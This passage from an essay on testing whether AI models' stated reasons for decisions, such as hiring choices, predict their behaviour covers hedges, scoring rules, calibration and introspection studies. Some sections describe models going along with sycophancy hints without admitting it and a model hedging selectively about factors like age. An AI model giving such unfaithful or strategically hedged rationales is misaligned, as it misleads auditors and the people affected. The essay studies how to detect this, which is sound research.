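Checking the order also reveals little about a short rationale. Three factors have only six possible orders, so a model that assigned its degree words at random would get the order right one time in six. The CRPS scores each claim separately, so it can be used on a single claim, whereas a correlation depends on the other items in the dataset. Siegel and colleagues note that when mentions count only as yes or no, the correlation is highest if a rationale mentions exactly the factors whose effects exceed a threshold that depends on how the effects are distributed. Mentioning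 a certificate worth 17 points could therefore raise the correlation in one dataset and lower it in another.

Using both kinds of score helps to locate a fault. If the order is good over many rationales but the CRPS is poor, the words are informative and the levels are wrong, either because the model overstates its reasons or because the mapping does not match how the model uses those words. If the order is no better than chance, changing the levels will not help.

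Ranking also requires a single scale, which is a problem for claims that combine a degree word with a likelihood word. "Possibly the main reason" ranks above "likely a small role" by size, below it by certainty, and equal to it by expected drop, which is 9 points for both. A tester who uses a rank correlation has to pick one of these orders. The mixture does not require that choice because it keeps size and certainty separate until the result is known.

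## Whether a hedge should weaken the test

A tester who uses the mixture forecast treats "may" as lowering the stated probability, then scores the claim with the same rule as any other. In the running example, the model wrote that candidate A's references "may have played a role", and removing them lowered the rate by 3 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Without this forecast, one tester might excuse the claim because "may" committed the model to so little, and another might fail it because an employer needs to know whether the references mattered.

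### Excusing the hedged claim

A writer who says "may" claims less than one who makes a flat statement, so it seems unfair to hold them to the stronger claim. A null result doesn't contradict "may". Counting it as a failure would also discourage honesty, because a writer who is unsure and says so tells the employer more than one who is equally unsure but writes "because of her references".

Professional forecasters defend imprecise wording on similar grounds. Some told Lehner and colleagues that demands for clarity severely limit what they can express. "Backing down", for example, conveys that a government will accept less than it wanted, which is hard to reduce to a checkable event. *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) cites a study of Canadian intelligence analysts who were reluctant to give numerical probabilities, partly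 because they feared numbers would suggest false precision. A model that writes "may" could likewise have no basis for choosing between 30% and 50%.

This defence covers likelihood words but not degree words, because "partly" still implies some effect. It also has to apply in both directions. If a null result doesn't count against "may", a drop of 50 points shouldn't count in its favour. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes how pundits ignore this symmetry, claiming credit when something they said "could" happen does happen and denying blame when it doesn't. It quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who confidently forecasts that aliens may attack the Earth tomorrow and points out that he won't be wrong if they don't. A tester who applied the defence consistently would have to drop hedged claims from the test, so a model that hedged everything would never be tested.

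"May" also implies more about many claims together than about one. Even if each claim has only a 15% chance of being true, the bottom of the range for "may" in the sample mapping, the chance that 100 independent claims are all false is less than one in ten million.

### Refusing the excuse

An auditor who wants to know whether age affected a hiring decision learns little from "age may have played a role." Popper (1957), in *Science*, called it a soothsayer's trick to predict things so vaguely that the predictions can hardly fail. He held that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable event would refute it, and that a confirmation counts only if the prediction was risky. One risky prediction, from Einstein's theory of gravitation, was that stars near the sun would appear slightly displaced, which astronomers could check during an eclipse.

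Popper contrasted this with a 1919 conversation with the psychologist Alfred Adler. Popper described a child's case that didn't seem to fit Adler's theory, and Adler explained it at once without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that the new case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold. A tester who accepts "may have played a role" both after a drop of 50 points and after no drop is collecting confirmations in the same way.

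In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), the psychologist Paul Meehl turned this idea into a scale, using an imagined theory of climate. If the theory predicted only that it would rain at some time next April, nobody would be impressed when it rained. A correct prediction of rain on exactly 7 days might seem a lucky coincidence, but naming the 7 days would attract serious interest, and naming the amount of rain on each would suggest that the theory had considerable merit. "Her references may have played a role" belongs near the bottom of this scale, "mainly because of her experience" is higher, and a forecast of a drop between 45 and 55 points is higher still.

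Vague wording can also mislead the person who acts on it. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) recounts how the American joint chiefs of staff put the chances of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba at about 30% but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". President Kennedy allegedly took this to mean better odds. The report's author later said they had expected people to read the phrase as "not too good".

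Lehner and colleagues expect memory to make this worse, because a forecaster will probably remember "fair chance" as a low probability if the event didn't happen and a high one if it did. Popper warned against rescuing a theory by reinterpreting it after the result. A written mapping from hedges to probabilities, fixed before the edit is run, prevents this.

These are good reasons not to let a hedge excuse every outcome, but they don't justify treating "may" as a flat assertion. Popper allowed for degrees of testability, and a 40% probability can be tested over enough claims. Meehl adds that a failed prediction refutes only the combination of the theory, the auxiliary assumptions and the conditions of the experiment. When we test a rationale, the assumptions include the mapping from hedges to probabilities and the conditions include a clean edit, so a failed prediction could be due to either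 of these rather than the rationale.

The auditor's need also depends less on the scoring than it seems. Once a tester has removed the applicant's age and rerun the model enough times, the measured effect shows whether age mattered, whatever the rationale said. The wording matters most when nobody can run that test. Karvonen and colleagues similarly consider self-explanations most valuable when no other method can check them. An auditor can then reasonably ask for a more definite statement about age, but marking a justified "may" as false won't produce one.

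### Changing the forecast and keeping the standard

The remaining approach applies one proper scoring rule to every claim and lets the hedge affect only the forecast. Suppose a reader takes "almost certainly because of her experience" to mean 95% and "her references may have played a role" to mean 40%. The table gives the Brier scores, with a constant 50% forecast for comparison. The last column assumes that claims hold as often as forecast, except in the last row, where the score is the same whether or not the claim holds.

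| Stated probability | Score if the claim is true | Score if it is false | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The hedged claim has a worse expected score than the confident one because its outcome is harder to predict. But the writer controls only the stated probability, and an accurate hedge gives the best expected score available. For a claim that has a 40% chance of being true, stating 40% has an expected score of 0.24 (lower is better), compared with 0.54 for stating 95% and 0.36 for stating 5%.

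The hedge is also barely better than answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25. It improves on that score by only 0.01, compared with about 0.20 for the confident claim. An auditor who complains that "may" is uninformative is therefore often right, even if the model used the word perfectly.

How much a hedge tells readers depends on what they expected. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 5% chance that the order of the applications mattered, and the model writes that the order may have played a role. If the true chance is 40%, the employer's own estimate has an expected score of 0.36, and believing the model improves that score by 0.12. The hedged admission is much more informative here than the same hedge about an ordinary factor.

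The same rule rewards risk in the way Meehl wanted, so the tester doesn't need to add a bonus for boldness. In the running example, the logarithmic score for "mainly because of her experience" was 1.7 bits better than the uninformed baseline, but for "may have played a role" it was only 0.2 bits better. The prediction based on "mainly" scored higher because it could have failed badly and didn't.

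This approach's weakness is that it relies on the mapping from hedges to probabilities. A false "may" claim gets a Brier score of 0.02 if "may" is mapped to 15% and 0.49 if it is mapped to 70%, so the score for a single claim mostly reflects the choice of number.

### Calibration and resolution

Forecasts are *calibrated* if claims given a probability of 40% hold 40% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. They have *resolution* if claims given different probabilities hold at different rates. A forecaster who always states the overall rate at which claims hold is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution.

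The Brier score combines both. Suppose a tester groups *N* claims by their stated probability. Group *k* contains *nₖ* claims with the stated probability *fₖ*, of which a share *oₖ* hold, and *ō* is the share that hold overall. The average score is then

Brier = Σ (*nₖ*/*N*)(*fₖ* − *oₖ*)² − Σ (*nₖ*/*N*)(*oₖ* − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*)

The first sum measures miscalibration and the second measures resolution, which lowers the penalty. The last term depends only on how many claims hold, so the writer can't affect it by changing the wording.

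For example, suppose 100 claims each have a 95% chance of holding and another 100 each have a 40% chance. On average, 67.5% of all the claims hold. The table compares marking the difference between the two groups with three ways of not marking it.

| Wording | Miscalibration | Resolution | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certainly" for the first 100, "may" for the rest | 0 | 0.076 | 0.144 |
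| "May" for all, read as 40% | 0.076 | 0 | 0.295 |
| "Almost certainly" for all, read as 95% | 0.076 | 0 | 0.295 |
| "May" for all, with its value fitted to 67.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.219 |

Hedging everything doubles the penalty. In this example, never hedging results in the same penalty, because 67.5% is midway between 40% and 95%. Fitting the probability assigned to "may" to the writer's record removes the miscalibration but can't restore the resolution the writer lost by using one word for everything.

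The political forecasts that Lehner and colleagues scored were well calibrated but had limited resolution. Readers inferred an average probability of 74% for events that happened and 52% for events that didn't. The forecasts achieved about 28% of the maximum possible resolution. In another study, intelligence analysts gave 580 numerical forecasts about the same regions. These forecasts were about as well calibrated as the ones Lehner and colleagues scored, but their adjusted resolution was higher, at 0.58 compared with 0.24.

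The documents' selection of subjects also limits resolution, since 61% of the scored forecasts had inferred probabilities between 70% and 90%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that expressing forecasts in words destroys resolution. To measure a rationale's resolution fairly, the tester needs to choose the factors and include some that the rationale leaves out.

A small vocabulary can also limit resolution. Mellers and colleagues report that when researchers rounded the probabilities given by the best forecasters in a series of tournaments to the nearest 10%, the forecasters' scores became significantly worse, so the finer distinctions had carried information. A writer with only "likely" and "possibly" can't express such fine distinctions, although a model that uses its hedges erratically may have none to express.

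### Small effects need larger experiments

A modest claim is hard to confirm, but that calls for more runs of the model rather than a weaker test. "Partly because of her certificate" implies a small effect, which is easily lost in the noise. More runs raise the experiment's *statistical power*, the probability that it detects an effect that exists.

If the rate is *p* before the edit and *q* after it, the number of runs of each version that gives 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level is roughly

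*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the drop, halving the drop roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. The table treats the measured drops in the running example as the true ones.

| Factor | Drop in points | Runs of each version for 80% power | Power with 30 runs |
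|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 50 | about 12 | 99% |
| Certificate | 17 | about 110 | 31% |
| References | 3 | about 2,400 | 6% |

The formula uses a normal approximation, which is rough for 12 runs but good enough for planning. With 1,200 runs, a 3-point drop would be two standard errors from zero, and the experiment would still miss it about half the time, so the figure for the references is 2,400 runs, twice as many.

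With 30 runs, a tester who rejects a "partly" claim whenever the drop isn't statistically significant will miss a real 17-point effect about seven times in ten. Accepting weaker evidence for hedged claims would reduce these mistakes, but it would also let through more factors that had no effect. With about 110 runs, the tester would detect the effect four times in five at the usual significance threshold.

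Refuting a modest claim also takes many runs, because failing to find an effect doesn't show that it is absent. In the sample mapping, "partly" starts at a drop of 8 points and "mainly" at 32. If a factor truly has no effect, the tester needs about 310 runs of each version for an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of 8 points, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Ruling out a drop of 32 points takes about 20 runs of each.

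More runs help only if the claim specifies a minimum effect size. Meehl (1990) describes a paradox in which greater statistical power makes theories easier to refute in physics but harder to refute in much of psychology. *Nudging aside Meehl's paradox* explains that physics theories typically predict a value, while psychology theories typically predict only whether a relationship is positive or negative. Meehl thought the hypothesis of no effect at all was almost always false, so a large enough study will nearly always detect an effect.

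Without a minimum effect size, each additional run would make it easier for the vaguest claims, such as "played a role", to pass. Given a million runs, even the font of an application might have a detectable effect, and a claim about its direction would be right half the time by luck. The sample mapping requires an effect of at least 4 points, which prevents such a small effect from confirming the claim.

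### What each rule encourages a model to write

A score can change the behaviour it measures if someone uses it to train models or choose between them. Suppose the evidence available to a model supports a 40% chance that a factor mattered. The model can write that the factor "may" have mattered, state without a hedge that it did, which the reader takes as 95%, or leave it out, which the reader takes as 10%. The table gives the expected Brier score of each choice under the three rules.

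| Rule | Write "may" | Make a flat claim | Leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged claims are exempt | 0 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Hedges are ignored | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| "May" means 40% | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

If the test exempts hedged claims, "may" becomes the best wording for this factor, but also for factors in which the model has high confidence, so training would lead the model to hedge everything. If the test ignores hedges, the best choice is to leave the factor out, and the employer would lose a warning that was right 40% of the time. Only the last rule makes "may", the honest wording, the best choice for this factor without also rewarding it where the model has better information.

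That advantage disappears if the tester scores only the factors a rationale names. A model that makes two calibrated claims, one at 95% and one at 40%, has an average expected score of 0.144, but it can lower this to 0.0475 by leaving out the 40% claim. The tester has to set the list of factors beforehand and score omissions too.

Counting only the true causes that a rationale mentions creates the reverse problem, because wrong guesses go unpenalized. Karvonen and colleagues found that untrained models often wrote longer explanations with more distinct guesses, which can inflate such a score. A model could say that every feature of an application "may" have mattered and never miss a cause. The Brier score would penalize each of those guesses if its probability was too high.

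Selective hedging is harder to catch. Suppose a model writes "may have played a role" about 90 ordinary factors, of which 30 mattered, and about 10 embarrassing ones, such as age or sex, all of which mattered. Since 40 of the 100 factors mattered, reading "may" as a 40% probability looks perfectly calibrated, even though the correct figure for the embarrassing factors is 100%.

The average score does little to discourage this. If the model stated the right probability for each group, its average would improve only from 0.24 to 0.20, and a small reward for sounding innocent could outweigh that gain. The tester therefore has to calculate calibration separately for the factors that would concern an auditor, and needs enough examples of them to do so.

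People have an obvious motive for such hedging. In the Canadian study that Dhami cites, another reason analysts gave for avoiding numbers was that someone could easily use the numbers to evaluate the analysts' performance. A language model could end up hedging in the same way without that motive. If its training rewards answers that sound fair, and nobody checks the hedges, "may" could become its usual way to mention age. We don't know whether current models do this, but separate calibration could help us find out.

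Training on the score can also change the decisions the rationale is supposed to explain. A model could improve its forecasts by relying on experience alone, which would make its choices easier to predict but perhaps worse. Karvonen and colleagues raise the related problem that the results used for training come from the original model, but the model gradually changes during training. In a preliminary experiment, they penalised departures from the original model's behaviour on ordinary conversations. The behaviour stayed almost unchanged, but predictions about it did not improve.

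### When the hedges are missing

CHIVE's experiments on training models to explain themselves suggest that confident explanations are not a safe alternative to hedged ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to answer questions about why they had behaved as they did. Each training answer was a structured report that listed causes, marked "supported", with the edits supporting them, then rejected hypotheses, marked "refuted", with the edits that had failed to change the behaviour. The reports used no label between these two.

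The researchers then gave these self-explanations to five other models, which predicted whether particular edits would change the behaviour. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help any of the five. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest of the five but made the strongest less accurate than they were with the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong. The strongest models already predicted well without help, so relying on these counterfactuals was more likely to make their predictions worse.

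In another test, users asked a model whether the writer of an online post had behaved badly and added their own opinion. The model agreed with the user in every case, but the user's opinion had changed its verdict in only half of them. Before training, Qwen3-8B attributed the verdict to the user's opinion in about 1% of cases of either kind. After training, it did so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and 82% of those where it hadn't.

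The larger model did better, naming the opinion in 61% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 31% of those where it hadn't. Claude Opus 4.8 read the same conversations as an outside observer and blamed the opinion every time. Explanations that always give the same cause have no resolution, however confidently worded, so it did no better than chance.

These experiments didn't compare hedged explanations with unhedged versions of the same content, so they can't separate the harm done by confidence from the harm done by errors. If claims are right 40% of the time, reading them as 95% certain instead of 40% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.54. A hedge gives a capable observer a reason to rely more on the conversation itself, though it doesn't correct the wrong claims. A tester could check this by adding hedges to the trained models' explanations, based on how often similar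 claims had been right, and seeing whether the strongest observers' predictions recovered.

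## Checking the mapping and asking for numbers instead

Every score in the running example depends on a written mapping and on the reader who applies it. Another reader could score the same rationale differently, so a tester needs to know how much the verdict depends on the reader. Numbers given by the model are harder to interpret than they look, although asking for them seems to avoid this problem.

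### Three verdicts on the same texts

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three automatic readers on the same material. Twelve models that reason in writing before answering took 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint pointing to a particular wrong answer. The hint might be a professor's opinion or an answer the model had supposedly given before. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and each reader judged whether the model's reasoning in those cases acknowledged the hint.

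The simplest method searched for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and classified 74.4% of the cases as faithful. Adding a vote by three language models on the cases without a match raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to decide whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, classified 69.7% as faithful.

Agreement between readers depended on the type of hint. Young measured it with Cohen's kappa,

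*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

where *pₒ* is the share of cases on which two readers agree and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. For sycophancy hints, which invite the model to go along with someone's opinion, the search with votes counted 97.3% of cases as faithful and Sonnet counted 53.9%. Two unrelated readers with those rates would agree 53.7% of the time. These two agreed 56.5% of the time, so kappa was only 0.06. In 883 of the 2,034 cases the search with votes said yes and Sonnet said no, and in only two cases it was the other way round. Kappa was highest, at 0.42, for hints that exploit the way answers are graded.

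The choice of reader also changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the search with votes and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. For DeepSeek-R1, the two readers gave 94.8% and 74.8%. Yanda Chen and colleagues had reported 39% in 2025, using different prompts, another version of the model and another classifier.

### Mention and dependence

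Young traces most of the disagreement to the difference between mentioning a factor and depending on it. In a typical sycophancy case, the model writes that a professor suggested answer B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. A keyword search passes this text because it mentions the professor, but Sonnet fails it because the model claims independent analysis and mentions the professor only in passing.

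Both readings are defensible, but they suit different purposes. The mention alone is enough for an auditor who wants a warning that the model was given a professor's opinion. The text will mislead someone who wants to know what the model would have answered without the opinion, because it implies the answer would still have been B, but the model gave a different answer when the hint was absent.

A yes-or-no label forces the reader to choose between these purposes because it has no value for a factor that the model mentions and then plays down. With a graded reading, the reader could state the probability that removing the hint would change the answer, perhaps 90% for "mainly because the professor suggested it", 30% for the text above and 10% for a text that never mentions the professor. Since the answer did change, the Brier scores, where lower is better, would be 0.01, 0.49 and 0.81, so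 playing down the hint scores badly but better than never mentioning the professor.

Readers would still disagree about the 30%. If one read the text as 20% and another as 50%, they would score it 0.64 and 0.25. That difference is large, but it no longer turns a pass into a fail. Young suggests scoring the degree of dependence as an alternative, but did not test it. The comparison also included only cases in which the model had followed the hint, so a model that always attributed its answer to the professor would have scored perfectly. A graded test also needs cases in which the hint had no effect.

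### Checks before scoring

The tester should fix the mapping before seeing any results, including the numbers for each word, the treatment of silence, the edits, the scoring rule, the baseline and the text that counts as the rationale. The choice of text can matter more than any of the numbers. In Young (2026), *Lie to Me*, the companion study that produced the 10,276 cases, a keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working but only about 28.6% of the answers that followed. A tester who had not specified the text in advance could choose between those figures afterwards.

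Several readers should then fill in the slots independently, and the tester should report how well they agree. Narrow questions probably help readers agree. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 language models choose the better of two responses and compare them on separate qualities, such as specificity. When two models preferred different responses, they still agreed 85.9% of the time on which response had more of a given quality. That figure excludes two models with a strong bias towards one position, and any comparison where a model's answer changed when the responses swapped places. Agreement was lower for some important qualities, at 64.2% for factual accuracy.

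This suggests asking readers to identify the rationale's claims about each factor, then using the written rule to reach the overall verdict. The tester should report agreement separately for each kind of claim. Young's overall kappa of 0.28, reported alone, would have hidden that there was almost no agreement on sycophancy.

The readers should not know the outcome of the edits or, if possible, the answer. If they know the model rejected a well-qualified woman, they may read "her age may have played a role" as a confession, but give the same words less weight if she got the job. To avoid this, one reader can fill in the slots from the full text, and a second can assign the numbers without seeing the answer or the factors' names. This also limits the effect of prior beliefs.

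### Two rationales that change places

After scoring, the tester should repeat the calculation with other plausible mappings. Suppose a second model makes the same decisions as the first, with the same measured effects, and gives the same rationale except that it writes "slightly because of her certificate" instead of "partly". The certificate's measured effect was 17 points, and the sample mapping centres "partly" on 24 points and "slightly" on 7.

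Another tester objects that the ranges for "slightly" and "partly" overlap. "Slightly" already covers effects up to 12 points, so she maps "partly" to 14 to 46 points, centred on 30, and keeps everything else the same. The table gives the CRPS under both mappings (lower is better).

| Rationale | Certificate, sample mapping | Certificate, her mapping | Average of three claims, sample mapping | Average of three claims, her mapping |
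|---|---|---|---|---|
| "partly" | 4.9 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| "slightly" | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The rationale with "partly" is better under the sample mapping, but the one with "slightly" is better under hers. The order changes when the centre for "partly" passes about 28 points. No evidence about how people use the word is precise enough to show which side of 28 it belongs on, so the tester should not call either rationale better.

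Other conclusions hold under either mapping. The uninformed baseline averaged 12.3, so both rationales still beat it easily, and changing the mapping lowers the skill of the one with "partly" only from 60% to about 55%. The tester can therefore claim that these rationales help predict the model's behaviour, but not that one helps more than the other.

With a dozen words in the mapping, trying alternatives by hand takes too long. A program can draw a value for each word from its plausible range, keep only the draws that preserve the accepted order of the words, and rescore everything a thousand times. The tester then reports the range of scores and how often each rationale scores best. This range reflects only uncertainty about the mapping. It leaves out sampling noise, which would prevent a firm ranking with 30 runs of each version even if everyone agreed on a value for "partly".

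### Fitting the mapping and swapping the hedges

If the tester fits a mapping to one model's record, the claims used for fitting must not appear in the test. Cao and colleagues fitted the weight of each quality on 75% of their data and measured the result on the rest. With all the training data, the models' average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. With only 32 labels from each dataset, fitting made two of the four models slightly worse, while with 256 labels all four improved. A mapping has far fewer words than the 87 weights they fitted, but rarely used words can still have too few examples to fit reliably.

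When dividing the data, the tester should keep all the claims about one application together, because they share the runs of the complete version.

The last check is to swap one hedge for another in an otherwise identical rationale. Suppose a language model gives the numbers directly, without a table, and assigns 45 points to "mainly because of her experience" and 38 to "partly because of her experience". The centres in the sample mapping are 52 and 24, so the swap should have changed the number by 28 points, but it changed it by only 7, a quarter of the intended difference. The model takes most of its number from the factor rather than the hedge. Petridis and colleagues' round-trip test would not reveal this, because it presents the hedges alone.

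Swapping degree words can also show whether the model's hedges are informative. Swapping "mainly" and "partly" in the running example raises the average CRPS from 4.9 to 14.7, but the difference in one rationale could be luck. If a tester shuffles the degree words within each of several hundred rationales and the average score hardly changes, the model is placing the words more or less at random.

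### Asking the model for weights

The alternative is to ask the model to state, as a number, how much weight it gave each factor. To test such answers properly, a researcher must know the true weights and be sure the model cannot guess them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) arranged this by training OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to apply known weights.

The researchers invented 100 agents, each with a different kind of choice to make. An agent named Macbeth, for example, was choosing between condos. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each agent had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. Macbeth was therefore as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Each agent chose the option with the higher weighted sum. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each agent, without showing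 them the weights.

Next they had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind them. These learned weights correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the random ones. In separate conversations, where the models could not see their earlier choices and infer the weights from them, the models reported how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the original models, without the training, correlated with the same learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos could not explain the result.

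A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. Training the models on correct reports for half of the agents raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also helped when the models chose on behalf of new agents, for which they had received no preferences and used their own. Those correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. These last figures are the most relevant to ordinary rationales, because the preferences that a rationale describes are usually the model's own.

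In an October 2026 replication, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau trained five sizes of Qwen3, an openly available model family, on the same kind of choices. Every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its new preferences accurately. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters correlated negatively with their choices, and the researchers could not explain why.

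Even the large model learned to choose well long before it learned to describe its choices accurately. At one point in a tuned training run, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. Later in the run, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report. Atkinson and colleagues selected the run's settings partly for the accuracy of the reports, so another run might not reach 0.83. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the model with 31 billion parameters reported accurately, but the small one did not. Choosing well therefore doesn't show that a model can describe its choices, and a tester has to check each model's reports separately.

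These experiments do not show how the models arrive at their reports. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on the choices may have taught the models to give the right numbers without introspecting. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, similarly note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring the decision as it happens. The source doesn't matter for a forecast as long as the number is right. But stored knowledge would be about a kind of decision, such as how Macbeth chooses between condos, so it could miss something unusual that affected the one answer a rationale is meant to explain.

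### Numbers against named reasons

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared numerical scores with a simpler report that names only the most important attribute. Models from four families chose between two options, such as two drugs, each described by four attributes at a low, medium or high level. After each choice, the model named the attribute that had mattered most. In a fresh conversation, it instead scored how decisive each attribute was, from 0 to 1. A logistic regression fitted to earlier choices correctly predicted 80.4% of new ones, and the researchers took the attribute that contributed most to each prediction as the main influence on that choice.

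On average, the attribute that the models named matched this driver 61.0% of the time, and the attribute with the most decisive score matched it 61.3% of the time. Using scores raised the match rate in some cases and lowered it in others. GPT-5-mini with low reasoning rose from 66.5% to 78.7% on drugs, while Qwen3-14B without reasoning fell from 70.3% to 46.0% on policies.

The comparison puts both methods at a disadvantage. When a model chose against the regression's prediction, which happened about a fifth of the time, it would normally name an attribute that favoured its actual choice, and this counted as a mismatch even if the explanation was true. A truthful model could therefore hardly have matched much more than 80% of the time. The test also used only the highest of the four scores and ignored the differences between them, which are the main reason to ask for scores.

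### How well people know their own weights

For more than fifty years, psychologists have compared people's stated weights with the statistical weights inferred from their choices. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early work in 1971 and concluded that people tend to overstate their reliance on minor cues and understate how far a few cues dominate. A model with the same bias might report weights of 50, 30 and 20 where the measured effects are 50, 17 and 3, which would rank the factors correctly but greatly overstate the weaker two.

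Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a more complete failure in 1977. Shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Language models also seem to leave position out of their reasons. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of models choosing hotels, a hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the total influence on the choices, but at most 0.7% of the models' stated reasons mentioned it. One model cited brand in 55% of its reasons, although brand accounted for only 2.0% of the influence. Still, how often a model mentioned an attribute tracked that attribute's influence fairly well overall, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85.

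Later studies of people found more self-knowledge. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty showed around 1990 that many people could pick out their own statistical weights from a set that included other people's, even when the weights they had stated were inaccurate. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, puts the usual correlation between stated and statistical weights at 0.40 to 0.70. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of is about 0.80. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reported the weights behind their own preferences, the correlation was at the bottom of the usual human range before training and at the top afterward. Reilly and Doherty's method would be easy to try on a model by showing it several sets of weights and asking which set describes its choices.

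### What a number gains and what it may lose

A numerical weight can express distinctions that "mainly" and "partly" cannot, and no reader has to interpret a hedge. But a weight alone doesn't give a forecast. Logistic regression adds up the weighted factors to get the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the rate at which the model gives the answer. Suppose that a model reports a weight of 60 for experience and the starting rate is 80%. If every 10 points of weight add 0.4 to the log-odds, removing the experience lowers the rate to 27%. If they add 0.1, the rate falls only to 69%. The reported weights could correlate perfectly with the true ones in both cases, so the tester would still need a mapping from weights to changes in the rate.

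It is better to ask for the quantity that the experiment measures. A tester can score the answer to "If her application did not mention her experience, in how many of 30 runs would you prefer candidate A?" without any mapping. Asking for a low and a high figure as well gives the spread of the forecast. The question also avoids the ambiguity of "mainly", which could refer to rank, share or size.

However, the answer is a new statement, not a translation of the old one. The model is answering a different question, perhaps in a different conversation, and may draw on different information. If it wrote "partly because of her certificate" and now predicts a drop of 60 points, the tester cannot assume that "partly" meant 60 points, because the model may have changed its account.

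The question itself can affect the answer. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied this in eight models for four affective states, including wellbeing and interest. They tracked each state with a probe, a measure of internal activity built by comparing, for example, happy responses with sad ones. At each turn of a conversation, they also asked the model to rate the state from 0 to 9. Asking for a rating shifted the probe's reading by about three standard deviations, as did a neutral question about the length of the last response. Where ratings and probe readings were clearly related, readings taken before the rating question explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings on average, compared with 13.6% for readings taken after it. The ratings therefore gave little information about the model's state before the question, which the researchers had wanted to measure.

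That study concerns affective states, not decision weights, and its largest model had 27 billion parameters. The parallel is also imperfect because a preference learned in training is the same in every conversation, so a question cannot displace it as easily as a passing state. A tester can also check a reported weight against the model's choices. The result is more worrying for questions about one particular answer, such as why the model just preferred candidate A, because whatever was specific to that run may be gone by the time the model responds.

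Asking about a list of factors also makes the model address factors that its rationale left out. If the tester asks about the order of the applications, the model must give a number for it even if the rationale never mentioned it. The number may be useful, but it hides an omission that would have misled an employer. Asking for one number per factor also loses some conditions. For example, "Her experience, but only in combination with her certificate" requires a prediction for removing both factors together, which separate numbers can't express.

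A tester who can rerun the model should therefore collect the rationale first, then ask for the numbers in a separate conversation, and score both against the same edits. If the numbers predict better, the model can supply information that the reader did not get from its words, and either the wording or the mapping may be at fault. If the words predict better, the numbers left out information that the words conveyed. An employer who receives only the sentence must rely on the words either way.
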